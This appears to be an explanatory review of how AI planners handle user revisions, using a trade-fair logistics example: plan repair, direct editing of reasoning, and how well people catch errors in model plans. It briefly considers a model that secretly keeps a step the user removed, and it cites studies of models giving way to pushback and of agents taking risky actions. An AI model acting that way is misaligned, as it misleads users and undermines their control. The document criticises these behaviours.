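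When one step breaks, the number of steps that need checking depends on how the steps are connected. Tewari counts the ordered pairs of steps in which the second depends on the first, directly or through other steps. If a plan of *n* steps has *R* such pairs and a randomly chosen step breaks, an average of 1 + *R*/*n* steps need checking, including the broken one. Plan C has four steps. The evening check depends on the truck booking, and collecting the rental depends on the other three steps, which makes four pairs and an average of two steps to check. The average would be one for four independent steps and 2.5 for four steps in a single chain, so plans with long chains are harder to repair.

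Repeated repairs can leave a plan that nobody would have chosen from the start. Tewari calls this accumulated awkwardness "patch debt" and concludes that at some point it is better to rebuild. So far the evidence for the theory is mostly numerical checks on thousands of made-up cases, but its advice is easy to follow. Since drafting takes little time, the model can prepare both a repaired plan and a rebuilt one and tell the manager that keeping her truck costs $100 more. Her answer also helps the model estimate the penalty more accurately.

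*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of revising travel itineraries that had lost a flight, a hotel or an attraction. In 375 cases where one item was lost and a valid repair existed, planning afresh succeeded 96.0% of the time and a classical repair program 95.7%. To plan afresh, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the request and a solver built the itinerary. The repair program used no language model. Planning afresh changed 6.6 items on average and kept 65% of the itinerary, while repair changed one item and kept 93%.

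The solver had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, so a penalty like the one above would probably have narrowed the gap. When several items disappeared at once, planning afresh with Gemini had the highest success rate. In a third method, a language model edited the itinerary directly. This changed about as little as the repair program did, but it fixed only 73% to 85% of the cases where one item disappeared, depending on the model.

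Losing a hotel always breaks the plan, but a person's revision may leave it valid. If the manager raises her limit on lateness from 5% to 10%, plan C still satisfies every condition, so a repair program that acts only on broken steps won't change it. But plan A, the truck without the rental, is now acceptable and $1,200 cheaper. When someone relaxes a condition, the model should look for a better plan even if the current one is still valid. The objective with a penalty handles this, since dropping the rental changes one booking and lowers the total if the penalty is below $1,200. Finding the closest valid plan is a separate problem, and *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presents what it describes as the first method guaranteed to solve it.

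Before any of this, the model has to work out what the person changed. In Allen and Ferguson's evacuation example, "Don't send the truck to Abyss" removes one way of rescuing the people there, while "Forget about the people at Abyss" removes the goal. Their system first looks for the part of the plan that a request could refer to, so "Send truck one to Abyss instead of Bath" requires an existing action that sends truck one to Bath. If Bath is part of the goal, the system changes the goal and plans again. Otherwise it replaces the actions that send the truck there and adjusts the rest of the plan to fit. The manager's "forget the rental" is ambiguous in the same way. She may want to rent from another firm or to have no backup, and having no backup raises her chance of an empty stand from 4% to 10%.

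### Chat messages, direct edits and formal constraints

Most people revise a plan by sending another message. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this fails. The model may spoil something that was right, ignore the correction, or accept it and then make new errors in later steps. In the manager's case, the model might move the truck to another day, reserve the same rental firm again, or reserve a new firm but still send the driver to the old one's address.

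Choi and colleagues suspect that the old mistake does harm because it stays in the conversation, where the model reads it again each time. They propose that the person instead correct the faulty passage in the model's answer and delete whatever depends on it. The model then continues writing from that point.

In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let people edit the model's chain of thought in a similar way. Their software marks the edited passages, removes the text after them except for section headings, and hides the old numbers so that the model can't copy them. A second language model condenses the result into a prompt, and the first model tries the problem again.

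In *Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), the person comments in ordinary words. A small language model uses each comment to edit the main model's reasoning by removing a step, rewriting a step or adding guidance at the end. The main model continues from the edited reasoning and gives a new verdict on the claim it is checking.

All three teams compared their method with ordinary chat. The scores are the percentage of problems solved, except for Sahnan and colleagues, who used F1 (out of 100) for choosing the right verdict. The last two columns show the scores after up to nine rounds of feedback for Choi, four for Zhou and three for Sahnan.

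| Test | Before feedback | With chat | With direct edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues: hard mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 92.8 |
| Choi and colleagues: graduate-level science, Gemma-3-4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues: 20,000 mathematics and science problems | 54.2 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
| Sahnan and colleagues: claims from fact-checking websites | 17 | 24 | 28 |

In these tests, a program with access to the right answers gave the feedback, so the scores show how well models use good advice. The advantage of direct editing may also shrink as models improve. Sahnan and colleagues found that direct editing led chat by four points, but the 95% interval runs from −4 to 12, so the lead could be chance, and it fell to two points with some larger models. Choi and colleagues tested only open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues tested three commercial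 models that are now old, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. Direct edits raised the share of corrections that fixed the targeted step by 11 to 13 points in each, for example from 67% to 79% for GPT-4o.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit of direct editing comes from removing the mistake from the conversation. Choi and colleagues also tried sending the edited answer as a chat message, leaving the old conversation in place. On the science questions, Gemma scored 51.6 this way, nearly as high as with direct editing. On the mathematics problems, Qwen scored 85.8, no better than with ordinary chat. Sahnan and colleagues found that telling the model in chat to edit its own reasoning worked slightly worse than ordinary chat.

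Their mathematical argument for direct editing is weaker than it seems. They prove that chat can't match the best possible edit, however informative the feedback, but they assume that a mistake always does some harm while it remains in the conversation. That assumption is plausible, but it's what the experiments have to show.

Choi and colleagues used logic puzzles, in which clues determine every cell of a grid, to test whether corrections reach later steps. After each round, they measured how many of the flagged cells the model fixed, how many wrong cells it fixed without being told, and how many correct cells stayed correct. In chat, over 90% of the correct cells stayed correct in each round. But as the conversation went on, the models fixed fewer of the flagged cells, and they eventually fixed fewer than 10% of the unflagged wrong cells. Direct editing did better on unflagged cells in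 every round and on flagged cells in the later rounds. Even with direct editing, the models sometimes overwrote a correction when they returned to the same cell.

Even when each condition has a better than 90% chance of surviving a revision, a plan with many conditions will often lose at least one. If each of ten settled conditions independently has a 95% chance of surviving, all ten survive only about 60% of the time. Advice on one weakness similarly led Liu and colleagues' household planners to break constraints they had previously met.

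Direct editing can also lose constraints. Zhou and colleagues start a fresh session and assume that the question and the edited reasoning contain everything the model needs. That is usually true of an exam problem. But if the manager mentioned her 5% limit three messages earlier, and neither the original request nor the edited text includes it, the model will continue without it. A planner built this way should therefore copy every condition into the request before the model continues.

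People seem to want both chat and direct editing. Choi and colleagues asked 15 researchers to revise summaries of papers they knew, using chat, direct edits or a free mixture. The researchers rated direct editing above chat on all five questions, with the largest difference in fatigue, and rated the mixture highest. Several liked to restructure with chat first and then polish by hand. One objection to chat was that the model undid edits they had already accepted. Direct editing was little help to people who could see that something was wrong but didn't know how to fix it. A practical obstacle is that most commercial providers don't let users make a model continue from edited text.

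Sahnan and colleagues had five people, two of them professional fact-checkers, try both methods on 14 claims. The participants preferred the edited reasoning overall, partly because the model sometimes forgot the claim during a chat. However, one participant found that the editing model had misread a comment and changed the wrong thing, which was hard to recover from. When a model makes an edit for someone, that person needs to see the change before the main model continues.

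A person's revision can also go to a solver. *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework* (Favier, La and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT demonstration. A language model breaks the user's sentence into simpler constraints and explains its choices, so that the user can object to a misreading. The model then writes the constraints in PDDL3, a formal planning language, and a program checks the syntax. A different language model translates the result back into ordinary words so that the user can compare it with what they meant. The solver then finds a plan, and an animation shows the user how it would run.

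She can also switch individual constraints on and off. The planner applies every active constraint each time it runs, so a correct earlier constraint can't lose influence as an old message can. It computes the whole plan from the constraints, so a change carries through to every later step it affects. But some revised problems become slow to solve or have no solution. Constraints must also refer to something in the formal description of the problem. The manager could rule out a haulier, but the solver couldn't use "something less stressful for my team" until somebody defined stress. Favier and colleagues report no experimental results.

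Horn and Gnad, in *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, did test such a system. Their PlanCopilot puts ChatGPT-5.4 in front of an existing tool for exploring sets of plans. A user can require or forbid an action and ask which choices would rule out the most plans. The language model only translates questions into commands and explains the replies, following fixed recipes for common requests. Ten volunteers with no experience of planning software used both PlanCopilot and the original tool, which takes typed commands, in an order that varied. They solved all 12 block-stacking tasks with PlanCopilot in an average of 16 minutes, compared with an average of 9.5 tasks in 45 minutes with the original tool. Everyone was faster with PlanCopilot.

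The original tool is notoriously terse, so this result shows mainly that ordinary language is easier than commands. Horn and Gnad didn't test a language model working without the solver, which they call the most important comparison to add. They found that PlanCopilot still made mistakes. It once reported a figure that contradicted the solver's output, and when one participant switched to German, it confused removing a requirement with forbidding the action. For the manager, that would be like confusing "I no longer need a rental" with "a rental is not allowed". The errors were rare, and users could recover by asking again.

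Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest that the weak point is translating the request into requirements. Their method for planning afresh used the same solver code with three language models, which only extracted the requirements from the request. It fixed 96% of the repairable itineraries with Gemini, 90% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 89% with Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 125 other cases, a required hotel was unavailable and no plan was possible. The system recognised all of these with Gemini but only 68% with DeepSeek. A solver can guarantee only that a plan meets the conditions it received, so it's worth showing the person those conditions in plain words, as the MIT demonstration does.

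### When the person's edit makes the plan worse

A revision can also make the plan worse. Suppose the manager moves collection of the rental from Sunday evening to Monday morning, which saves $100. The organisers stop accepting deliveries on Sunday night, so the backup is now useless. Plan C now costs $5,100 and is late 10% of the time, which raises its expected cost from $6,800 to $9,100. She would do better with plan A, which costs $1,100 less and has the same risk.

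When the model sees a problem with a user's revision, it should tell her, even though there are good reasons to let her decide. She may know something the model doesn't, such as an exemption from the organisers, and the model could be wrong about its figures or about what she cares about. It's also her firm's money, and a planner that resists her instructions isn't really under her control. But if the model complies without mentioning the problem, she won't know to tell it about an exemption that would settle the matter.

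If the model objects once and then does as the manager says, she gets the information and still makes the decision. When TRAINS-95 warned its user about bad weather at Toledo, he kept his route and the planning continued. But if a model comments on every edit, people will stop reading its comments. A rough rule is to speak up when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the interruption. If reading a warning takes $5 worth of her time, a warning about the $2,300 at stake is worth giving even if there is only a 0.3% chance that she will change her mind. For an edit that wastes $20, the chance would have to be above 25%. The model should also state a consequence she can check, such as "Deliveries close on Sunday night, so this backup can't arrive in time," rather than just ask "Are you sure?"

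The model could also refuse to proceed. This seems excessive when only the manager would bear the loss, since she can make the bookings herself and will probably stop consulting the model. Refusing is easier to justify when the edit endangers someone else, like the driver who would have to work through the night, or breaks a rule she has no authority to change, such as the finance department's cap. Between objecting and refusing, the model can hold back only the step that can't be undone, such as paying a nonrefundable deposit, until she confirms it.

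The model shouldn't accept the edit on the screen and keep the Sunday collection without telling her. The result might be better, but she could no longer trust that the plan she reads is the one the model will follow.

OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree in their published guidance on what a model should do when it disagrees with a user's instruction. Under the late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should raise concerns when it thinks an instruction is mistaken, suggest an alternative, and respect the user's decision unless a higher rule forbids it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution gives the example of a user who wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Claude may decline any task, but it shouldn't secretly deliver a weaker result.

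The Model Spec tells the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. Anthropic's constitution notes that waiting for an answer during a long task can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, for instance by making its choices clear and reversible. It should be most willing to pause just before a potentially destructive action. So the model can compare rental firms without asking the manager, but should check with her before it cancels the truck.

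These documents describe how models are meant to behave, but in practice models have often given way too quickly. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues asked ten models classification questions and then challenged the answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions. Pushback led a model from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. A model that never gave way would have missed those corrections, so the difficulty is telling good objections from bad ones.

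Models may also comply when they have the knowledge to object. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked models to write notes telling people to avoid one drug and take another, though the two were the same drug under its brand and generic names. The models could match the names, yet the GPT models complied every time. Telling the models that they could refuse and should first recall the relevant facts made refusals far more common. All this evidence comes from models released by 2025, and none of it involves a person editing a plan. Newer models may resist better, but designers should test whether they do.

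Direct editing could make the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that if a person's correction is wrong, the model may follow it faithfully and invent reasons for it. The strength of their method is that the model continues from the corrected text without arguing, but it does the same when the correction is bad. In Choi and colleagues' version, the manager's edit becomes part of the model's own answer. If she replaces "Sunday evening" with "Monday morning", the model may carry on as though it had chosen Monday itself, and its reason for choosing Sunday may have been deleted with the old text.

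One remedy is to keep the old plan and compare it with the new one before the model continues. This comparison can be a separate request that includes both plans and all the conditions, so that the model doesn't have to criticise the manager while carrying out her edit. A solver makes the check easier, provided the formal description includes the Sunday deadline. It will then reject the Monday collection however confident she sounds, and it can also calculate that her risk has risen from 4% to 10%.

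### Staying within a revised scope

A revision also changes what the model may do. When the manager approved plan C, she authorised a truck and a rental at $1,200. By ruling out the rental firm, she withdraws part of that permission, but it's less clear what she now permits instead. The new firm costs $400 more, and the agent may already have paid the old one a deposit that it would lose by cancelling. Her message implies that she wants another rental, but she hasn't agreed to either expense. The agent can find the new firm, work out both costs, and ask her about them together.

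Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the user and the model should agree on a scope of autonomy that sets out which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects, including costs, are acceptable, and when the model has to stop and ask. Anthropic's constitution lists, among the standards of a good professional, staying within what one has been asked and authorised to do. Under either document, the agent shouldn't treat the manager's approval of the old plan as approval of whatever replaces it. She can avoid some questions by agreeing a margin in advance, such as letting the agent replace any booking if the total rises by no more than $200.

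Revisions during execution are harder, because the agent may have several steps under way. If the manager rules out the rental firm while the agent is filling in that firm's booking form, the agent should stop before submitting it. If it has handed the booking to another agent, the change has to reach that agent as well. A system like Cocoa replaces later steps in the on-screen plan when an edit makes them incoherent, but a step that has already started needs a separate instruction to stop.

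Narrowing a plan achieves little if the agent then does what the user has just ruled out. Tang and colleagues' agents often took actions that the same models could recognise as risky, so telling an agent about a limit may not be enough to make it respect that limit.

This is a reason to enforce the scope outside the model, as Du and colleagues' software does when it blocks payments above a stated limit. But that software takes its limits from the user's request, so each revision has to update them too. If the manager cuts her budget from $6,000 to $5,700 and only the model receives the message, the software will still let the agent spend $6,000. If she approves the new rental at $1,600 but the old limit of $1,200 stays in force, the software will block the booking. The safest arrangement is a single list of conditions that the planner, the agent and the blocking software all read, and that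 only she can change.

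## Whether people find and fix errors in a model's plan

A model that carries out every revision faithfully still depends on the person to ask for the right ones. Suppose the model drafts plan C for the trade-fair manager but leaves out the Sunday evening check on whether the truck has arrived. The draft still has a truck, a reserved rental and someone to collect it, and it costs the same $5,200. But if the truck is late, nobody will find out in time to collect the rental. The chance of an empty stand is therefore 10%, as under plan A.

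The manager has to notice that the plan won't work, find what is missing, and add a step that fixes it. A check on Monday morning would be too late, because deliveries will have closed. She also has to be able to leave a sound plan alone. If the model had included the check and she had deleted it as unnecessary, she would have ended up with the same bad plan.

A person can be good at noticing flawed plans but bad at fixing them or at leaving good plans alone. Someone who distrusts every plan will notice all the flawed ones, but she will also rewrite good plans and spoil some of them. Someone else may sense that a plan is wrong and then change a step that was fine. Most experiments measure only some of these abilities. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes one that measures judging and repair separately. It counts how often people correctly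 call a model's answer right or wrong, and how often their feedback turns a wrong answer into a right one. The tests of Hippo and Vis-CoT mostly produced ratings and overall accuracy, which don't show how often people damaged something that was already correct.

### An experiment with 248 people and six plans

The most direct evidence on plans comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 crowd workers used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking flights and setting alarms. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment, so no real money moved.

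Each participant worked in one of four conditions. In the first, full automation, the assistant planned and acted alone. In the second, people could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps, and the assistant then carried it out. In the third, they left the plan as it was but approved, corrected or replaced each action. In the fourth, they took part in both planning and execution.

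He and colleagues picked three tasks where the assistant's plan was sound and three where it was flawed. In the currency task, a single step covered both buying euros and selling dollars. Since the assistant performs one action per step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The credit card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, though the request gave only the last five digits. The television repair plan ended with an unnecessary step to notify the user, which matched none of the assistant's actions.

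The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct. The ranges in the table cover the two groups that could edit.

| Task | The assistant's plan | Quality without editing | Quality with editing | Correct result, full automation | Correct result, people at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two actions in one step | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
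| Credit card payment | Missing step | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Needless step | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Sound | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 56% |

Editing improved one of the three flawed plans, made no clear difference to another, and made the third, the repair plan, a little worse. It lowered the quality of all three sound plans, which isn't surprising, since a plan that starts at the top of the scale can only go down. But the damage was sometimes large. When people edited the alarm plan and the assistant then ran it alone, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75%.

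Overall, people who both edited the plan and checked actions got a correct result 56% of the time, against 54% for full automation. People who only edited the plan did worst, at 47%, and people who only checked actions reached 53%. None of these differences was statistically significant. He and colleagues also report 58% for people who did both, but that figure leaves out cases in which editing lowered the plan's quality, so it misses some of the harm from editing.

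They conclude that people help more reliably by checking actions than by editing plans. The best evidence is the task of planning a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the assistant chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking its actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, though about three in four people still let the wrong itinerary through. On four of the other five tasks, people who checked actions without editing the plan did slightly worse than full automation. Among people who had edited the plan, checking was associated with better results on five of the six tasks, so it may have caught problems that their own edits had caused.

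### Trust in flawed plans

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Trust was calibrated if a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one, and the average score was about 0.5 in every condition, including those where participants could edit the plan. Among participants who couldn't edit, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones. They scored 0.5 because they trusted almost every plan and half of the plans were sound.

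The scoring has a weakness, because the researchers asked participants about the outcome but marked their answers against the quality of the plan. A participant who trusted the credit card plan therefore counted as wrong, although that plan led to a correct result in 78% of fully automated runs. That success rate is odd, because He and colleagues write that the assistant can't complete the task properly without the missing step. A participant who trusted the Japan plan counted as right, though it nearly always failed. The currency plan is the clearest case, because it never worked unless somebody edited it, and 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it.

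The flaws were also unusual. "Buy the euros, then sell the dollars" is a sensible plan to anyone who doesn't know that this assistant performs one action per step. A tutorial explained the rule, and a button listed the available actions, but spotting the flaw was more like proofreading code than judging a plan. The trade-fair manager is more likely to notice that nobody checks on the truck, because she knows how trade fairs work. However, agents do fail because of the quirks of their tools, and she will probably know less about those than these participants did after their tutorial.

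The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, and failed in about a third of cases even with a top-quality plan, usually because it filled in a wrong detail or produced no valid action. Success rates from such a weak agent are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The results are also limited because the tasks were simulated. Participants could earn a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and people may read more carefully when their own savings are at stake. They also couldn't return to the plan once execution had started, though real users usually can.

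People's reactions to a tidy plan with numbered steps are more likely to carry over to newer models, which write tidier plans. Even this is a guess until someone repeats the experiment with a current model and real tasks.

### Trust after a revision

Seeing a model respond to a correction may itself make people trust the plan more. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, gave 30 people puzzles in which a robot with two grippers has to move balls between rooms. Some plans came from a classical planning program that was always right, and others came from GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for half of the GPT-4o plans to be wrong.

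In one version, participants could choose one of two lines in GPT-4o's plan and have the model rewrite everything from there. This didn't make the planner better, since the same model did the rewriting. Yet the average trust rating afterwards was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 in the version without revision. Participants also judged slightly fewer plans correctly, 1.38 out of 2 compared with 1.52. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with two puzzles per version the study could have detected only large effects. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest overtrust as a possible explanation, because people may assume that a planner they can correct has fixed its mistakes.

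The manager might do this if she asks for a different rental firm and takes the model's quick response as a sign that the rest of the plan is in order. But replacing the firm doesn't show her that the plan is missing a check on Sunday evening.

In the same experiment, participants rejected about one in eight of the classical program's plans, all of which were correct. They accepted an average of 1.76 out of 2.

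In another version, participants read an explanation before judging GPT-4o's plan, and their accuracy rose significantly, from 1.52 to 1.76 out of 2. The explanations stated whether the plan was right and, if it wasn't, which step broke the rules. A model that could reliably produce such explanations would hardly need a person to review its plans. Even after reading the explanations, participants still got about one judgment in eight wrong.

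### Finding an error in written reasoning

Several researchers have planted errors in a model's written reasoning and asked people to find them. These experiments used school problems rather than plans, but they measured how well people locate an error, which the studies of plans didn't.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested four displays of the same solutions on 125 students. One was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and used colour to link each number to its place in the question. One of these showed the text in segments, one looked like computer code, and one drew the solution as a graph. Most of the interactive displays let the reader step through the solution. The students judged whether each solution was right and, if it wasn't, named the faulty step.

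| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People judged solutions and located errors more accurately with all three interactive displays than with ordinary text, and the differences in time were not significant. The gain in locating errors, up to 19 percentage points, is stronger evidence for the displays than the gain in verdicts, because nine of the ten solutions each person saw were wrong. Someone who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. The experiment shows that a good display helps people catch errors, but it barely tests whether they wrongly reject sound reasoning. The statistics also need checking, because the paper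 reports exactly the same test result for verdicts, error location and time, which is unlikely to be right for all three.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed both correct and flawed solutions to 50 people recruited through university classes. GPT-5 wrote the solutions in six formats, and the researchers planted a single error in some of them. With a plain chain of thought, participants located the faulty step in 95.5% of the flawed solutions and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct ones. When GPT-5 wrote a plan first and then carried it out, they located the faulty step in 57.1% of the flawed solutions and reported an error in 19.2% of the correct ones. When it split the problem into smaller ones, they located the faulty step in 90.5% of the flawed solutions and reported an error in 20.8% of the correct ones.

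Participants' preferences conflicted with these results. The format with a plan was the most popular overall. More people picked the format with smaller problems as best for critical evaluation than any other, though it produced the most false alarms. Asking users which display helps them check a plan is therefore a poor way to choose a display.

In this paper, people judged a model's output better with a plain chain of thought than with the format that went straight to the answer, where they raised false alarms on 12.5% of correct solutions and located 60% of the errors. Adding structure to the chain of thought didn't help. The numbers are small. Each person judged one solution per format, and the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would match two and five mistakes among 26 solutions, a gap that chance could easily produce.

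Zhou's graph helped and Lim's plans didn't, but the two results are compatible. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues changed only how the screen showed the steps. Lim and colleagues prompted the model differently for each format, so the wording and length of the reasoning changed too. Arranging the same steps more clearly may well help a reviewer, even if asking a model to write its reasoning as a plan may produce text that is harder to check.

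Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) make a stronger claim against reasoning traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They chose high-school graduates who couldn't easily check answers to the questions, which came from a very hard Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and saw one of five kinds of supporting text.

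| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, but less so for full traces, which raised acceptance of right answers only. People judged wrong answers most accurately when shown arguments for and against, but each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the seven-point lead over no explanation may be due to chance. Still, the manager could easily ask the model for the best case against plan C along with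 the case for it, which might turn up an objection like "nobody checks whether the truck has arrived."

None of these experiments used professionals checking plans in their own field. The participants were crowd workers, students and recent school leavers. The newest model used, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Van Bruggen and colleagues studied expert radiotherapy planners, but they measured what the planners' edits achieved and gave them no known errors to find. Experts should notice more flaws than students, and they may also have stronger opinions about sound plans.

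### Why people miss errors

He and colleagues favour plausible wording as the explanation. The assistant's plans were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for, so they looked right. One participant left most of them unchanged because "they looked fine". The researchers didn't vary the wording of the plans, so their experiment can't confirm this, but Palod and colleagues provide some indirect support. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Feeling helped by an explanation seems to lead people to accept an answer, but it seems to be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Part of the gap may arise because models write more confusing traces when they get a problem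 wrong.

Another proposed cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal one sees. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate the percentage of United Nations members that are African. The median guess was 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65. A complete draft plan could likewise keep someone close to it, even if she would have planned quite differently on her own.

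There is little evidence for this in planning with a model. Testing it would require comparing people who edit a draft with people who first sketch their own plan, and none of the experiments here did that. The editing records from He and colleagues' study are consistent with it. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times, which suggests that they mostly trimmed what the assistant had written. But they may have done so because they found the plans too long, as some complained.

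A missing step should be harder to notice than a wrong one. A reader can check a written step by judging whether it is correct, but to notice a missing one she has to work out what the plan should contain, which means doing some of the planning herself. Every step in the manager's faulty draft is correct, so she could approve each one and still have a plan that fails.

This is a good argument, but the data barely test it. Editing improved the currency plan, which had two actions combined into one step, but not the credit card plan, which was missing a step. That compares only two tasks, and the tutorial had explained the currency flaw, which a "split step" button could fix. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested nine kinds of error, including missing steps, and found that no display was significantly better than the others at revealing any single kind. However, each participant saw only one example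 of each kind. Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and wrong premises, so the 95.5% success rate for plain reasoning doesn't show how well people find omissions.

In He and colleagues' experiment, people who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration than those who didn't, and people who checked actions reported more effort. Both groups were also less confident in the stage they had worked on. These results show that review is tiring, but not that tired people miss more errors. The participants under full automation are evidence against workload as the main cause of missed errors, because they had nothing to edit or approve and, on average, 86% of them still trusted the flawed plans. Workload may better explain why people spoil sound plans, since a rushed editor can delete a detail that the assistant needs.

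People may also miss errors because they don't know what the agent will do with a step. In He and colleagues' experiment, people could spot all three flaws only by comparing the plan with the assistant's list of actions. The researchers suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while people are still editing. In the currency task, they would have seen one purchase of euros and no sale of dollars. People with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at telling correct results from incorrect ones (a correlation of about −0.2), perhaps because they trusted the assistant more to begin with.

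### When review pays

If people fix some flawed plans and spoil some sound ones, whether they should review a plan depends on the share of plans that are flawed. Let *q* be that share, *f* the chance that a reviewer fixes a flawed plan, and *h* the chance that a reviewer spoils a sound one. Assume for now that fixing a flawed plan helps as much as spoiling a sound one hurts, and that review takes no time or effort.

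Without review, the share of good plans is 1 − *q*. With review it is *qf* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*), which counts the flawed plans she fixes and the sound plans she doesn't spoil. Subtracting one from the other leaves *qf* − (1 − *q*)*h*. This is positive when

*q* > *h* / (*f* + *h*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer fixes 40% of flawed plans (*f* = 0.4) and spoils 10% of sound ones (*h* = 0.1). Review then reduces the number of flawed plans only if more than 20% were flawed to begin with. If 30 plans in a hundred are flawed, she fixes 12 and spoils 7 of the other 70. If only 10 are flawed, she fixes 4 and spoils 9, which leaves 15 flawed plans.

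These two numbers depend on the four abilities. A reviewer who notices 80% of flawed plans, locates the fault in 80% of those and repairs 60% of the faults she locates has an *f* of about 0.4. If she also sees errors in 20% of sound plans and damages half of those by editing them, her *h* is 0.1. Lim and colleagues found a false alarm rate of about 20% with plan-like formats and about 8% with plain reasoning. At 8%, *h* would be 0.04 and the threshold would fall from 20% to 9%. Preventing false alarms can therefore matter as much as catching more errors.

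He and colleagues' results give rough estimates of *f* and *h* from real behaviour. The currency, alarm and flight tasks suit this because the assistant's success depended mainly on its plan. When people edited the plan and the assistant executed it alone, editing raised success on the flawed currency plan from 0% to 10%, so *f* was about 0.1. Editing also spoiled 21% of the alarm results and 6% of the flight results that would otherwise have been correct, so *h* averaged about 0.14. When people also checked each action, *f* was 0.13 and *h* about 0.045.

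| Case | *f* | *h* | Review pays when the share of flawed plans is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Illustration with fewer false alarms | 0.40 | 0.04 | 9% |
| Illustration with subtler flaws | 0.20 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Three tasks, editing the plan only | 0.10 | 0.14 | 58% |
| Three tasks, editing the plan and checking actions | 0.13 | 0.045 | 26% |

The last two rows come from one flawed plan and two sound ones, with about 60 people in each group. The flaw was also unusual, so the thresholds could be far off. They still suggest that 0.4 is optimistic for people who are new to a system.

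Review also takes time, and mistakes differ in cost. If a fix is worth *G*, a spoiled plan costs *S* and a review costs *c*, review pays when

*q* > (*hS* + *c*) / (*fG* + *hS*).

Restoring the missing Sunday check cuts the manager's chance of an empty stand from 10% to 4%, which is worth $2,400 on average. If spoiling a plan also costs her $2,400 and reading the plan takes $50 of her time, the threshold rises from 20% to 24%. If her wrong edits usually cost only $400, it drops to 9%. So she should review more readily when a missed flaw would be expensive and her own mistakes would be cheap or easy to undo.

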